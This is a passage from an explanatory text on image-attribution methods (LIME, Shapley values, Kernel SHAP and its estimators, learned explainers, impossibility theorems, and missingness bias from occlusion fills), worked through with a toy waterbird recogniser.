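Finding the best K superpixels exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, which uses the same absolute-value penalty as the sparse heads. It then fits their weights by least squares. Each weight w_i is the relevance of one superpixel.

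The width σ controls how much distant masks count. Suppose we fit the worked recogniser's score using each of the eight masks once, with D² equal to the number of hidden regions. The water then gets a weight of 2, and the beak and the feet get 3p each. These weights are the same as the average effects under RISE, except that p is now the weighted share of masks in which a region is visible, 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). The beak's weight ranges from 1.5 with a very wide kernel to nearly 3 with a very narrow one. It is larger than the water's when σ² is below about 1.44, so the ranking depends on σ, which a heat map doesn't show.

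The surrogate's score may differ from the recogniser's even on the image it explains. With σ² = 1, the beak and feet get 2.19 each, and the surrogate predicts a score of 4.78 for the full photograph instead of the recogniser's 5.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two further limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain why, because the colour covers the whole image. If the recogniser is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the sampled masks and reporting it with the explanation.

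In one example, "Why Should I Trust You?" uses a photograph that the Inception network gave a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". Each class has a separate explanation consisting of ten superpixels. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlights the fretboard, which helps explain why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Each explanation took about ten minutes to compute on the hardware of the time.

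### The wolf and husky experiment

The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow came from this paper. Ribeiro and colleagues made it bad on purpose by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They extracted features with a frozen part of Inception, up to its first max-pooling layer, and fitted a logistic regression on them as the head. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

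They then showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight decisions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

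| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs a second time. The cue was also unusually easy to find, because it was the only one that mattered and it filled whole superpixels.

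In a larger experiment, a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was 94% accurate on test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words and trained a second version, which was 88.6% accurate on the test messages and 69.0% accurate on the web pages.

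Online workers, 100 for each explanation method, chose which of the two versions of the classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at identifying the second version, although the first had higher test accuracy. They did better with LIME than with a greedy method that removes the most influential words one at a time, but the greedy explanations also helped.

### Why two runs of LIME can differ

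LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same image can give different values. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because masks far from the original image get little weight. But a narrow kernel leaves fewer masks with substantial weight, which can increase the noise.

In the worked recogniser, if we draw N masks with each region visible half the time and weight them equally, the standard error of the estimated difference between water and beak is about 2.1/√N. With 20 masks, that is 0.47, almost as large as the true difference of 0.5. With 1,000 masks, it is 0.07.

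More masks don't help if two regions are tied. Suppose K is 2 and the kernel is wide. The lasso selects the water first, then adds either the beak or the feet at random, because both are equally useful. Two users could therefore get different explanations of what the recogniser relies on, one listing water and beak and the other water and feet. Fixing the random seed would make the runs agree, but it wouldn't make either explanation better.

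Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, compared LIME with two methods that estimate Shapley values. For one feature in each of two decision trees, they plotted the spread of 200 repeated estimates at several numbers of masks. They found that LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. More sampling reduces random variation but does not necessarily remove this difference, because LIME settles on its own weighted fit, which depends on the kernel.

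### Shapley values

To compute Shapley values, we reveal the regions one at a time and credit each region with the change in the score when it appears. A region's credit depends on the order, so we average over all orders. With d regions, and B for the set of regions that come before i in a given order, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) writes this as

φ_i = (1/d!) · Σ_orders [u(B and i) − u(B)].

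In the example recogniser, the beak adds 3 to the score if the feet are already visible and nothing otherwise. It comes after the feet in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is (3 × 3)/6 = 1.5.

We can also group the orders by which regions are already visible. A set S of visible regions then has the weight |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!. For the beak, this uses all eight masks in four pairs:

| Already visible | Score without beak | Score with beak | Change | Weight |
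|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| feet | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1/6 |
| water | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| feet and water | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is again 1.5. The feet have the same value by the same calculation. The water adds 2 in every case, so its value is 2, and the three values add up to 5.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only this way of dividing a payoff satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, list as follows:

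- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the score with everything visible and the score with everything hidden, here 5 − 0.
- Symmetry: regions with the same effect in every combination get the same value, as the beak and feet do.
- Dummy: a region that never changes the score gets 0.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. The part 3·h1 gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), the part 2·h2 gives (0, 0, 2), and together they give (1.5, 1.5, 2).

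Lundberg and Lee applied this result to explainers. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction with a sum of one number per visible feature. They showed that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties. Local accuracy means that the sum matches the recogniser's output for the input being explained. Missingness means that an absent feature gets 0. Consistency means that a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

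The theorem is a reason to use Shapley values only if one wants these properties. Occlusion is consistent, for example, but its values don't add up to the score. Someone who wants to know how much the score changes when the beak is removed still needs the occlusion value of 3 rather than the Shapley value of 1.5.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the values with human judgement. In one story, three men share a prize of $1 for each question the highest scorer answers correctly. They answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they share $5, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money and found that their most common answer agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested. This is evidence that people find the division fair, but a fair division among players need not predict what a network will do.

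Shapley values also depend on how we divide the image into regions. If the recogniser gives a score of 3 only when three regions are all present, and 0 otherwise, each region gets 1. If we merge two of them, the merged region and the remaining one get 1.5 each, although the recogniser is unchanged.

### Kernel SHAP

Shapley values can also come from a fit like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit gives exactly the Shapley values if a mask with k of d regions visible has the weight

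π(k) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k)·k·(d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. They call the method Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when nothing or everything is visible, which forces the surrogate to match the recogniser on those two masks. With ten regions, a mask with one or nine visible regions has a weight of 0.1, and a mask with five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's kernel favours masks close to the full image, whereas this one gives as much weight to nearly empty masks as to nearly full ones.

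*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats Kernel SHAP as a case of local function approximation, which requires choosing a type of simple model, a way to alter the input and a measure of error. On images, LIME differs from Kernel SHAP only in its weights and its limit of K regions.

With three regions, the six masks between empty and full all have a weight of 1/3. The fit gives 1.5, 1.5 and 2 with an intercept of 0. If we instead weight all eight masks equally, without forcing a match on any of them, the slopes are the same but the intercept is −0.75:

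| Visible | Score | Kernel SHAP surrogate | Equally weighted surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| beak | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| feet | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| water | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| beak and feet | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| beak and water | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| feet and water | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| all three | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |

The equally weighted surrogate is off by 0.75 on every mask. The Kernel SHAP surrogate is exact on four masks and off by 1.5 on the other four. With the threshold of 2.5, it would label the beak and water "waterbird", but the recogniser labels them "other". So a surrogate built from exact Shapley values can still approximate the recogniser poorly.

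The slopes of the equally weighted fit are the Banzhaf values. They equal the Shapley values when no more than two regions interact, because both methods split a joint effect of two regions in half, but they differ for larger groups. If the score is 3 only when three regions are all present, and 0 otherwise, each region's Shapley value is 3/3 = 1, but its slope in the equally weighted fit is 3/4 = 0.75, so the slopes add up to 2.25 instead of 3. When an effect needs k regions, each region's Shapley value is 1/k of the effect, and its Banzhaf value is 1/2^(k−1) of it. For ten regions, these shares are 1/10 and 1/512.

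### Estimating the values from fewer masks

With 50 regions, exact Shapley values require 2^50 masks, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Evaluating them at 1,000 images a second would take about 36,000 years. Exact computation is NP-hard in general, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, so a fast exact method that works for every recogniser is unlikely. With 16 regions, only 65,536 masks are needed, which is one reason tests of estimators often use small grids, such as the 4×4 grid of image patches in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026).

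The simplest estimator samples orders at random. In the worked example, each order gives the beak either 0 or 3, so the standard error after N orders is 1.5/√N, or 0.15 after 100. A drawback is that each change in the score contributes to the estimate for only one region.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) discusses an alternative, maximum sample reuse (MSR), which uses every score to estimate each region's Shapley value. Its noise depends on the size of the scores rather than on the differences between them. Adding 100 to all eight scores of the worked recogniser would leave the Shapley values unchanged but make the MSR estimates much noisier.

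Their own method, Regression MSR, removes most of this noise by first fitting a model g, such as a set of decision trees, whose Shapley values are easy to compute. By linearity,

φ(u) = φ(g) + φ(u − g).

Regression MSR computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by MSR. A better fit of g leaves a smaller remainder, which makes that estimate less noisy. Witter and colleagues report errors up to 11 times lower than with sampled orders, 6.5 times lower than with Kernel SHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP solves the same regression as Kernel SHAP but samples masks according to their leverage, which is roughly how much each could influence the fit. According to *RelShap* (2026), all masks of the same size have the same leverage. With few masks, the tree version of Regression MSR did worse than Kernel SHAP because the trees had too little data.

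Most good estimators also use pairs. Whenever they run a mask, they also run its complement, which shows exactly the regions the mask hides. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this helps. Any score function splits into an even part, which is the same for a mask and its complement, and an odd part,

u_odd(S) = [u(S) − u(complement of S)]/2,

which changes sign between them. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, so taking the difference within each pair removes variation that would otherwise be noise.

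In the worked recogniser, six masks are enough to find the three values. The scores for the full and empty masks differ by 5, so the three values add up to 5. Beak and feet together score 1 more than water alone, so their values add up to 1 more than the water's value, which is therefore (5 − 1)/2 = 2. Feet and water together score 2 more than the beak alone, so the beak's value is (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5, and the feet have the remaining 1.5.

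This works because only two regions interact. *PolySHAP* (2026) cites a proof that Kernel SHAP with pairs is exact for any score in which features interact at most two at a time. With 50 regions, 50 suitable pairs, or 100 masks, would then be enough. Deep networks can combine many more regions, so Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP also fits interactions of three, five and more regions. It uses decision trees to select the ones that matter. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks, using about 100 masks per feature:

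| Estimator | Mean squared error, 16 image patches | Average rank, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled orders | 0.000120 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 3.25 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000010 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, but Regression MSR was slightly more accurate on the image task.

All these estimators decide how to sample before computing any scores. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead uses earlier scores to choose each new mask. It models the scores with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every mask. It then runs the mask that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. For example, if hiding the sky has hardly changed the score so far, the Gaussian process can learn to treat masks that differ only in the sky as similar, and the method can test other regions instead. Its tests stopped at 512 runs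 because choosing the masks is itself slow.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634, mainly by modelling only the odd part and updating the settings less often. In the paper's tests, adaptive choice gave a lower average error for the same total computing time when a single run took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough. A small image recogniser can run much faster than that, so it may be better to run more masks instead.

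The developers ran these comparisons themselves. The errors also measure only how close an estimate is to the exact Shapley value for a given fill, so they are not evidence that a user can answer their question with that value.

### Explainers trained to predict relevance

CXPlain trains a network to predict occlusion-style values in a single pass. *FastSHAP* (2021) does this for Shapley values without needing exact values to learn from. During training, it draws an image and a random mask S and penalises the squared error

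[u(S) − u(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i]²,

where the φ_i are the network's outputs and u(∅) is the score with everything hidden. The outputs must also add up to the difference between the scores with everything visible and with everything hidden. Among outputs that meet this condition, the Shapley values have the lowest average penalty, provided that training draws the masks according to the Kernel SHAP weights. Without the condition, the best outputs for the worked recogniser would be 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4 instead of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.

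The raw outputs of a network that estimates Shapley values may not sum to the required total. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes two remedies, a penalty on the gap and a correction that divides the gap equally among the outputs. If the outputs for the recogniser in the worked example are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.9, they fall 0.3 short of 5, so the correction adds 0.1 to each.

This loss depends on the recogniser only through its scores on masked images, and those scores don't depend on the explainer's weights. Training the explainer therefore requires many queries to the recogniser but none of its gradients.

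The masking model of Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, does need them. It outputs a mask M with values between 0 and 1, and training minimises

λ1·TV(M) + λ2·AV(M) − log f_c(X with M visible) + λ3·f_c(X with M removed)^λ4.

Here X is the image and f_c is the probability of class c. TV is low for smooth masks and AV is the mask's average value, so the first two terms favour a smooth, small region. The third favours a region that is enough for the recogniser to identify the class, and the last penalises any probability of that class that remains when the region is removed. The mask changes the image that the recogniser receives, so training the explainer requires the gradient of the class probability through the recogniser. Dabkowski and Gal therefore say that the method works for any differentiable classifier. Despite the paper's title, the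 method treats the recogniser as a strict black box only after training.

Each of three recognisers had its own masking model, trained on 250,000 ImageNet images and able to process over 100 images a second. In an early version of the training, the model always masked the main object in the image, whichever class was specified. The corrected training specified a wrong class 30% of the time and rewarded an empty mask in those cases. More generally, a trained explainer can do well by learning where objects usually are instead of what the recogniser uses.

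In *What you see is what you classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a similar network, the Explainer, which produces maps for all classes in one pass. They say it needs no access to the classifier's internals. Their summary does not address whether this also holds during training, as it would have to if the classifier were a strict black box.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

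People often use relevance values to predict how the output would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. They prove that such conclusions can fail for any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the values add up to the output for the input minus the average output over a baseline, which can be a set of reference inputs or a single one, such as a black image.
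- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would have if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

The question is how the output behaves when one feature changes by up to δ, for example whether it rises or falls. A single feature is enough to see the difficulty. Suppose a region's brightness x is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Consider three models, each with an output of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 0.5:

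| Model | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Trend near 0.5 | Relevance value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | rising | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | falling | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | flat | 1 |

Completeness fixes the value at f(0.5) − f(0) = 1 for all three models, so we cannot infer the trend from it. If there are more features, we can add the same functions of the other features to each model, and by linearity this feature's value stays at 1.

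The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Without the second assumption the theorem would fail, since for a linear model the trend can be inferred from the attribution values.

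Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as a statistical test. Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting a hypothesis, such as "rising", over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it over all models with the alternative behaviour. The theorem says that for any test based only on the relevance values,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

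Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. "No better than random guessing" therefore describes the worst case over all models in the class. The values may still be informative about the networks people actually train, but relying on this requires further knowledge of those networks.

By the theorem, methods that satisfy completeness and linearity cannot guarantee correct answers to questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, but SHAP satisfies both of these.

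Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for a very simple class of functions, f(x) = a·x^n − x, where n is at least 2, a is drawn from a normal distribution, and the baseline is suitably chosen. At x = 1, the sign of the relevance value disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, which is a high error rate but still better than chance.

They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three image collections. They then took 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, to check whether relevance values could predict if the output rises with the feature and if the output is unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME, which here used small random changes instead of grey superpixels, sometimes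 did much better on the tabular data. On images, all methods were close to guessing.

The image result provides little evidence about the heat maps people usually look at, because each feature was a single pixel and the change was small. It doesn't show whether relevance values predict the effect of hiding an entire region.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the example recogniser, because its regions are only ever visible or hidden, but the same problem appears. A second recogniser with the score 1.5·A + 1.5·B + 2·C and the same threshold also has Shapley values of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 for the full photograph. Hiding the beak lowers the first recogniser's score to 2 and changes its label, but lowers the second recogniser's score to only 3.5 and doesn't change its label.

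A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when removing it would raise the score. In another of Lundberg and Lee's stories, a sickness score is 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, yet removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model about it. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, one can try n random values of the feature within the range δ and conclude that it does if any of them shows an effect. If the output changes at most L times as fast as the feature, and an effect of size ε is large enough to matter, this test has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

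1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The number of queries needed grows exponentially if several features may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels of a watermark would require about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

Many practical questions need far fewer runs of the model. In the recogniser example, two runs are enough to find out whether hiding the beak changes the label. But a test like this answers only one question, and someone who doesn't yet suspect that the snow affects the result may still need a heat map to decide what to test.

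### The criticism from logic

Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones. They define relevance logically, counting a feature as relevant to a decision if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. Their notion of sufficiency is stricter than ReX's, because the set must preserve the label whatever values the other features take, whereas ReX requires this only when the other features are hidden.

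The worked recogniser shows one side of the objection. Its only minimal sufficient set is the beak and feet, yet the water has the highest Shapley value. This mismatch disappears if we divide the label instead of the score. If "waterbird" counts as 1 and "other" as 0, the Shapley values are 0.5 for the beak, 0.5 for the feet and 0 for the water.

Using the label doesn't always help. A recogniser might check for a beak when water is visible and for feet when it isn't, labelling the image "waterbird" if it finds that part and "other" if it doesn't. In a photograph with all three, water and beak form a minimal sufficient set, as do beak and feet, so the water is relevant. But revealing the water changes the label to "waterbird" when only the beak is visible, and to "other" when only the feet are. These effects cancel, so the water's Shapley value is 0, while the beak and feet get 0.5 each.

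Defenders of Shapley values can reply that a value of 0 means only that the feature's effects average out to zero over all orders, which is true of the water here. On this view, the example refutes only a common reading of 0, that the feature "plays no part in the decision".

They can also reply that the problem lies in the payoff being divided. If the payoff is 1 for a set of regions that is sufficient in the strict sense and 0 for any other set, the same formula gives 2/3 to the beak and 1/6 each to the water and feet. Adding a region never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no region has negative effects that could cancel its positive ones. Every region in a minimal sufficient set therefore gets a positive value, and all others get 0.

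This second reply preserves the axioms but makes the calculation much harder. Showing that 10 of 50 regions are sufficient would require testing every combination of the other 40, about a trillion masks for a single payoff. Sampling can find a combination that changes the label, but it cannot prove that none exists.

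## What does the extractor make of an input with parts removed?

The recogniser in the worked example counts a hidden region as 0, but a real extractor has no value that means "absent". It computes features from whatever pixels fill the region, and it learned those features from whole photographs without grey or black patches.

Suppose the fill is blue and h2 responds to blue as it does to water. Hiding C then leaves h2 at 1 and the score at 5, so the water's occlusion value falls from 2 to 0, although the head still multiplies h2 by 2. The water's Shapley value also falls to 0, while the beak and feet keep 1.5 each. These values add up to 3, the difference between the full photograph's score of 5 and the score of 2 that the blue fill gets alone. The efficiency axiom still holds, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

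A fill can also lower the class's score. Suppose the fill is grey instead and the edges of each grey patch lower the score by 1. Hiding the water now lowers the score to 2, so its relevance rises to 3 and the label changes to "other". Even a patch of sky that has no effect of its own would get a relevance of 1.

Edges are likely to cause trouble because the first layers detect them. The kernel that gave 10 on the left edge of the 7's stem gives 5 on the left edge of a mid-grey square on blank paper. The later layers receive the same number as they would from a stroke of pale ink.

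### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied these distortions, which they call missingness bias, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared a ResNet-50, for which they blacked out 16×16 patches, with a small vision transformer. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could drop the tokens of hidden patches instead of filling the patches in.

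Blacking out a random half of each photograph shifted the ResNet's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled one photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The transformer labelled the same animal "flatworm" or "sea slug".

Hiding half a photograph removes real evidence, so we should expect some change in the label. But the ResNet's labels changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues hid the least relevant patches first, whereas the transformer kept its label with large parts missing. They also measured how closely each new label was related to the old one in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Once a quarter of the photograph was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the photograph's content.

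The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the most relevant patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the patches selected with two different colours overlapped hardly more than two random selections would. The transformer's explanations always agreed, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour, so this agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

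The two networks also differ in architecture, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which covering large regions hurt convolutional networks more than transformers. But retraining the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out made its labels much more stable, which suggests that the lack of black patches in its original training is a large part of the problem.

### The search for a neutral fill

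Chanchal and colleagues compared four constant fills for the removed parts (the lowest pixel value, the highest, zero and the average) and found that none was best for every network and dataset. They tested three convolutional networks with 150 images from each of three datasets. They pasted each minimal sufficient set onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the network still gave the same label.

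The fill also affects how much of the image seems necessary. The table gives the average size of the sets that ReX found on ImageNet when they only had to preserve the label:

| Network | Lowest value | Highest value | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.8% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 9.7% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| RegNetY | 3.7% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

For ResNet-50, the largest average size is 2.4 times the smallest. For EfficientNet-V2, the sizes are nearly equal, but in its photograph of an ibex, the sets from all four fills included no part of the animal.

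This may be partly because a recogniser has to label every image, even a blank one. Chanchal and colleagues found that the probabilities for solid-coloured images were close to equal. If 1,000 classes each have a probability of about 0.001, a slight increase in one logit can put that class first, and a few background pixels may provide that increase. A set of such pixels preserves the label without containing much evidence for it. This is harder when the set must also preserve confidence. When the sets had to keep 90% of the original confidence, the average for ResNet-50 with zero fill rose from 2.9% to 11.0%.

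### More realistic fills

Blurring the hidden region avoids most of the sharp edges. Chanchal and colleagues credit Fong and Vedaldi with introducing blurring in 2017 to keep altered images closer to the training data. But blurring removes only detail. Blurred water is still blue, so if h2 responds to colour, the water's relevance would still be 0. A blurred image therefore tests only whether the recogniser needs the region's fine detail.

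Another approach is to replace the region with many likely contents and average the results. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed this idea, known as prediction difference analysis, for deep networks. With x_i for the hidden part and x_rest for everything else, the probability of class c without x_i is

p(c | x_rest) = Σ p(x_i | x_rest) · p(c | x_rest, x_i),

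where the sum runs over all possible contents of the hidden part. The relevance is the resulting drop in the log odds,

log2 odds(c | x) − log2 odds(c | x_rest),

with odds = p/(1 − p). A negative value means that the part counted against the class.

The earlier version of the method ignored the surrounding pixels and drew replacements from p(x_i), for example by copying the same patch from other images. Zintgraf and colleagues instead draw each 10×10 patch from a normal distribution that depends on the surrounding pixels in a 14×14 window. They draw ten samples at each patch position, then give each pixel the average relevance of all patches that contain it.

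In the worked recogniser, with the score turned into a probability as before, the water's relevance is 2.89 if none of the replacements contain water, 1.84 if half do, and 0.53 if nine in ten do. The last case is realistic when the patch lies in the middle of a lake. As Zintgraf and colleagues point out, a part is now relevant only if it affects the class and its surroundings don't predict it well. A reader can't tell from a low value alone which condition failed.

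The example maps concentrate more on the object when the replacements depend on the surroundings. These maps look better, but they can be wrong, because a recogniser may rely on the background. The method is also slow. A 224×224 image has about 46,000 patch positions and needs some 460,000 runs. One image took 20 minutes with AlexNet and 70 minutes with VGG16.

A narrow border doesn't contain enough information to predict the contents of a large region, such as a bird's whole head. Generative inpainting uses a second network to fill the region with plausible content. Early versions used generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, and newer ones use diffusion models. Chanchal and colleagues object that this adds another black box to the explanation. For instance, if the beak is removed but the bird's body is still visible, a good inpainter will probably paint a new beak.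 The score then stays at 5, and the beak's relevance is 0 because the inpainter has learned that birds have beaks. Someone who sees only the final heat map can't tell whether the inpainter replaced the beak or the recogniser doesn't use beaks.

### Removing regions inside the network

Dropping tokens avoids having to choose a fill for the removed parts, but it requires a transformer and control over its forward pass. An outside explainer with access only to inputs and outputs can't do it. Dropping tokens also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour, since a network trained on complete sets of tokens won't necessarily handle small ones well. The transformer in Jain and colleagues' experiments did, but that result may not hold for other networks.

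For convolutional networks, Chanchal and colleagues propose activation-deactivation, which switches off the inner activations that belong to hidden pixels. Their implementation, ConvAD, works as follows:

1. Run a convolutional layer and pass the mask through a matching operation, which gives the visible share of each activation's input window.
2. Set an activation to zero if this share is no higher than a threshold τ.
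3. Pass the remaining activations and the updated mask to the next layer, and repeat.

When nothing is hidden, the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original. In the example recogniser, hiding the water would set h2 to 0 whatever the water's colour, so the score would drop to 3 and the water's relevance would again be 2.

A window at the border of the mask covers both hidden and visible pixels, which causes a problem that Chanchal and colleagues call leakage. The first learned feature, h1, is an extreme case because it depends on both the beak and the feet. If only the beak is hidden, half of h1's input is still visible. With τ = 0, the setting in their experiments, h1 stays on and the hidden beak still counts. With τ = 0.5, h1 switches off, but in a real network this setting also discards information from visible pixels near the border.

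Chanchal and colleagues report that sets found with ConvAD kept their label on new backgrounds more often than sets found with fills, by 30 to 40% on average. The ConvAD sets were also larger, at 7.1% of the image for ResNet-50, 16.3% for EfficientNet-V2 and 7.7% for RegNetY. A larger piece of the original photograph should keep its label more easily when the background changes, so size may account for part of the advantage. The ConvAD sets also covered different parts of the image from the fill sets. On the Dice score, which is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that don't overlap, sets from different fills scored 0.56 to 0.78 against one another but at most 0.47 against ConvAD's.

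ConvAD requires access to the network's inner layers, so it is no longer a black-box method. It also works only for convolutional networks.

### Correcting the output

A test from 2026 asks whether changes inside the network are necessary at all. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the recogniser and the fill alone and correct the logits afterwards. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z with

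R(z) = Wz + b,

and fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the whole one. With m classes, this takes only m² + m parameters, and the fitting problem is convex, as it is for a linear probe. As the bias grows with the hidden share of the input, they recommend a separate correction for each share.

They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs (q_k) and on whole ones (p_k):

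bias = Σ_k q_k · log(q_k/p_k).

Suppose a model labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but with random patches blacked out it labels 80% "healthy". The bias is then 0.2·log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8·log(0.8/0.5) = 0.19. In one reported example, masking irrelevant parts of a scan changed a transformer's label from "tumour" to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible.

Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It consistently reduced the bias and often did better than retraining the model or changing its architecture. Models with built-in support for missing features were not always less biased. XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts missing values, became more biased on two of the datasets when it used this support.

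They conclude that the bias is often a superficial effect in the output rather than a deep flaw in the learned representation. This can be true of the worked recogniser if each grey patch lowers the score by 1, because adding 1 for every hidden region then restores the right values. A separate correction for each share of the image hidden could do this. But if the fill is blue, the photograph scores 5 whether the water is visible or hidden. The error arises in the extractor, and no function of the score can tell the two cases apart because their scores are the same.

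The measure can also miss errors, since it would be 0 for a model that wrongly changed as many scans from "tumour" to "healthy" as the other way round. If a mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, yet MCal's training target is still "tumour", so the correction may weaken some of the drops in score that an explainer is supposed to detect. Sridhar and colleagues report better LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans, meaning that the top-ranked features alone preserved more of the model's confidence. But they had fitted the correction to preserve predictions on masked inputs, so some improvement of this kind was likely whether or not the ranking became more accurate.

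MCal needs whole and masked inputs, as well as logits, which some commercial services don't provide. Its relevance values describe the recogniser with the correction applied, so they may not hold for the original recogniser used alone.

Another 2026 method, described by Formby, Wang and Smith in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, changes the recogniser much more. It fills hidden regions with random noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the image. One network chooses the mask and is trained jointly with a classifier that sees both the masked and the whole image. Training penalises differences between the feature vectors of the two images. The classifier is therefore trained on noisy patches, and its accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary classifier on five tasks. However, the method can explain only classifiers trained in this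 way. Because the two networks learn together, the shape of the mask could also come to indicate the class, and the visible pixels would then not be the only evidence.

### True to the model or true to the data

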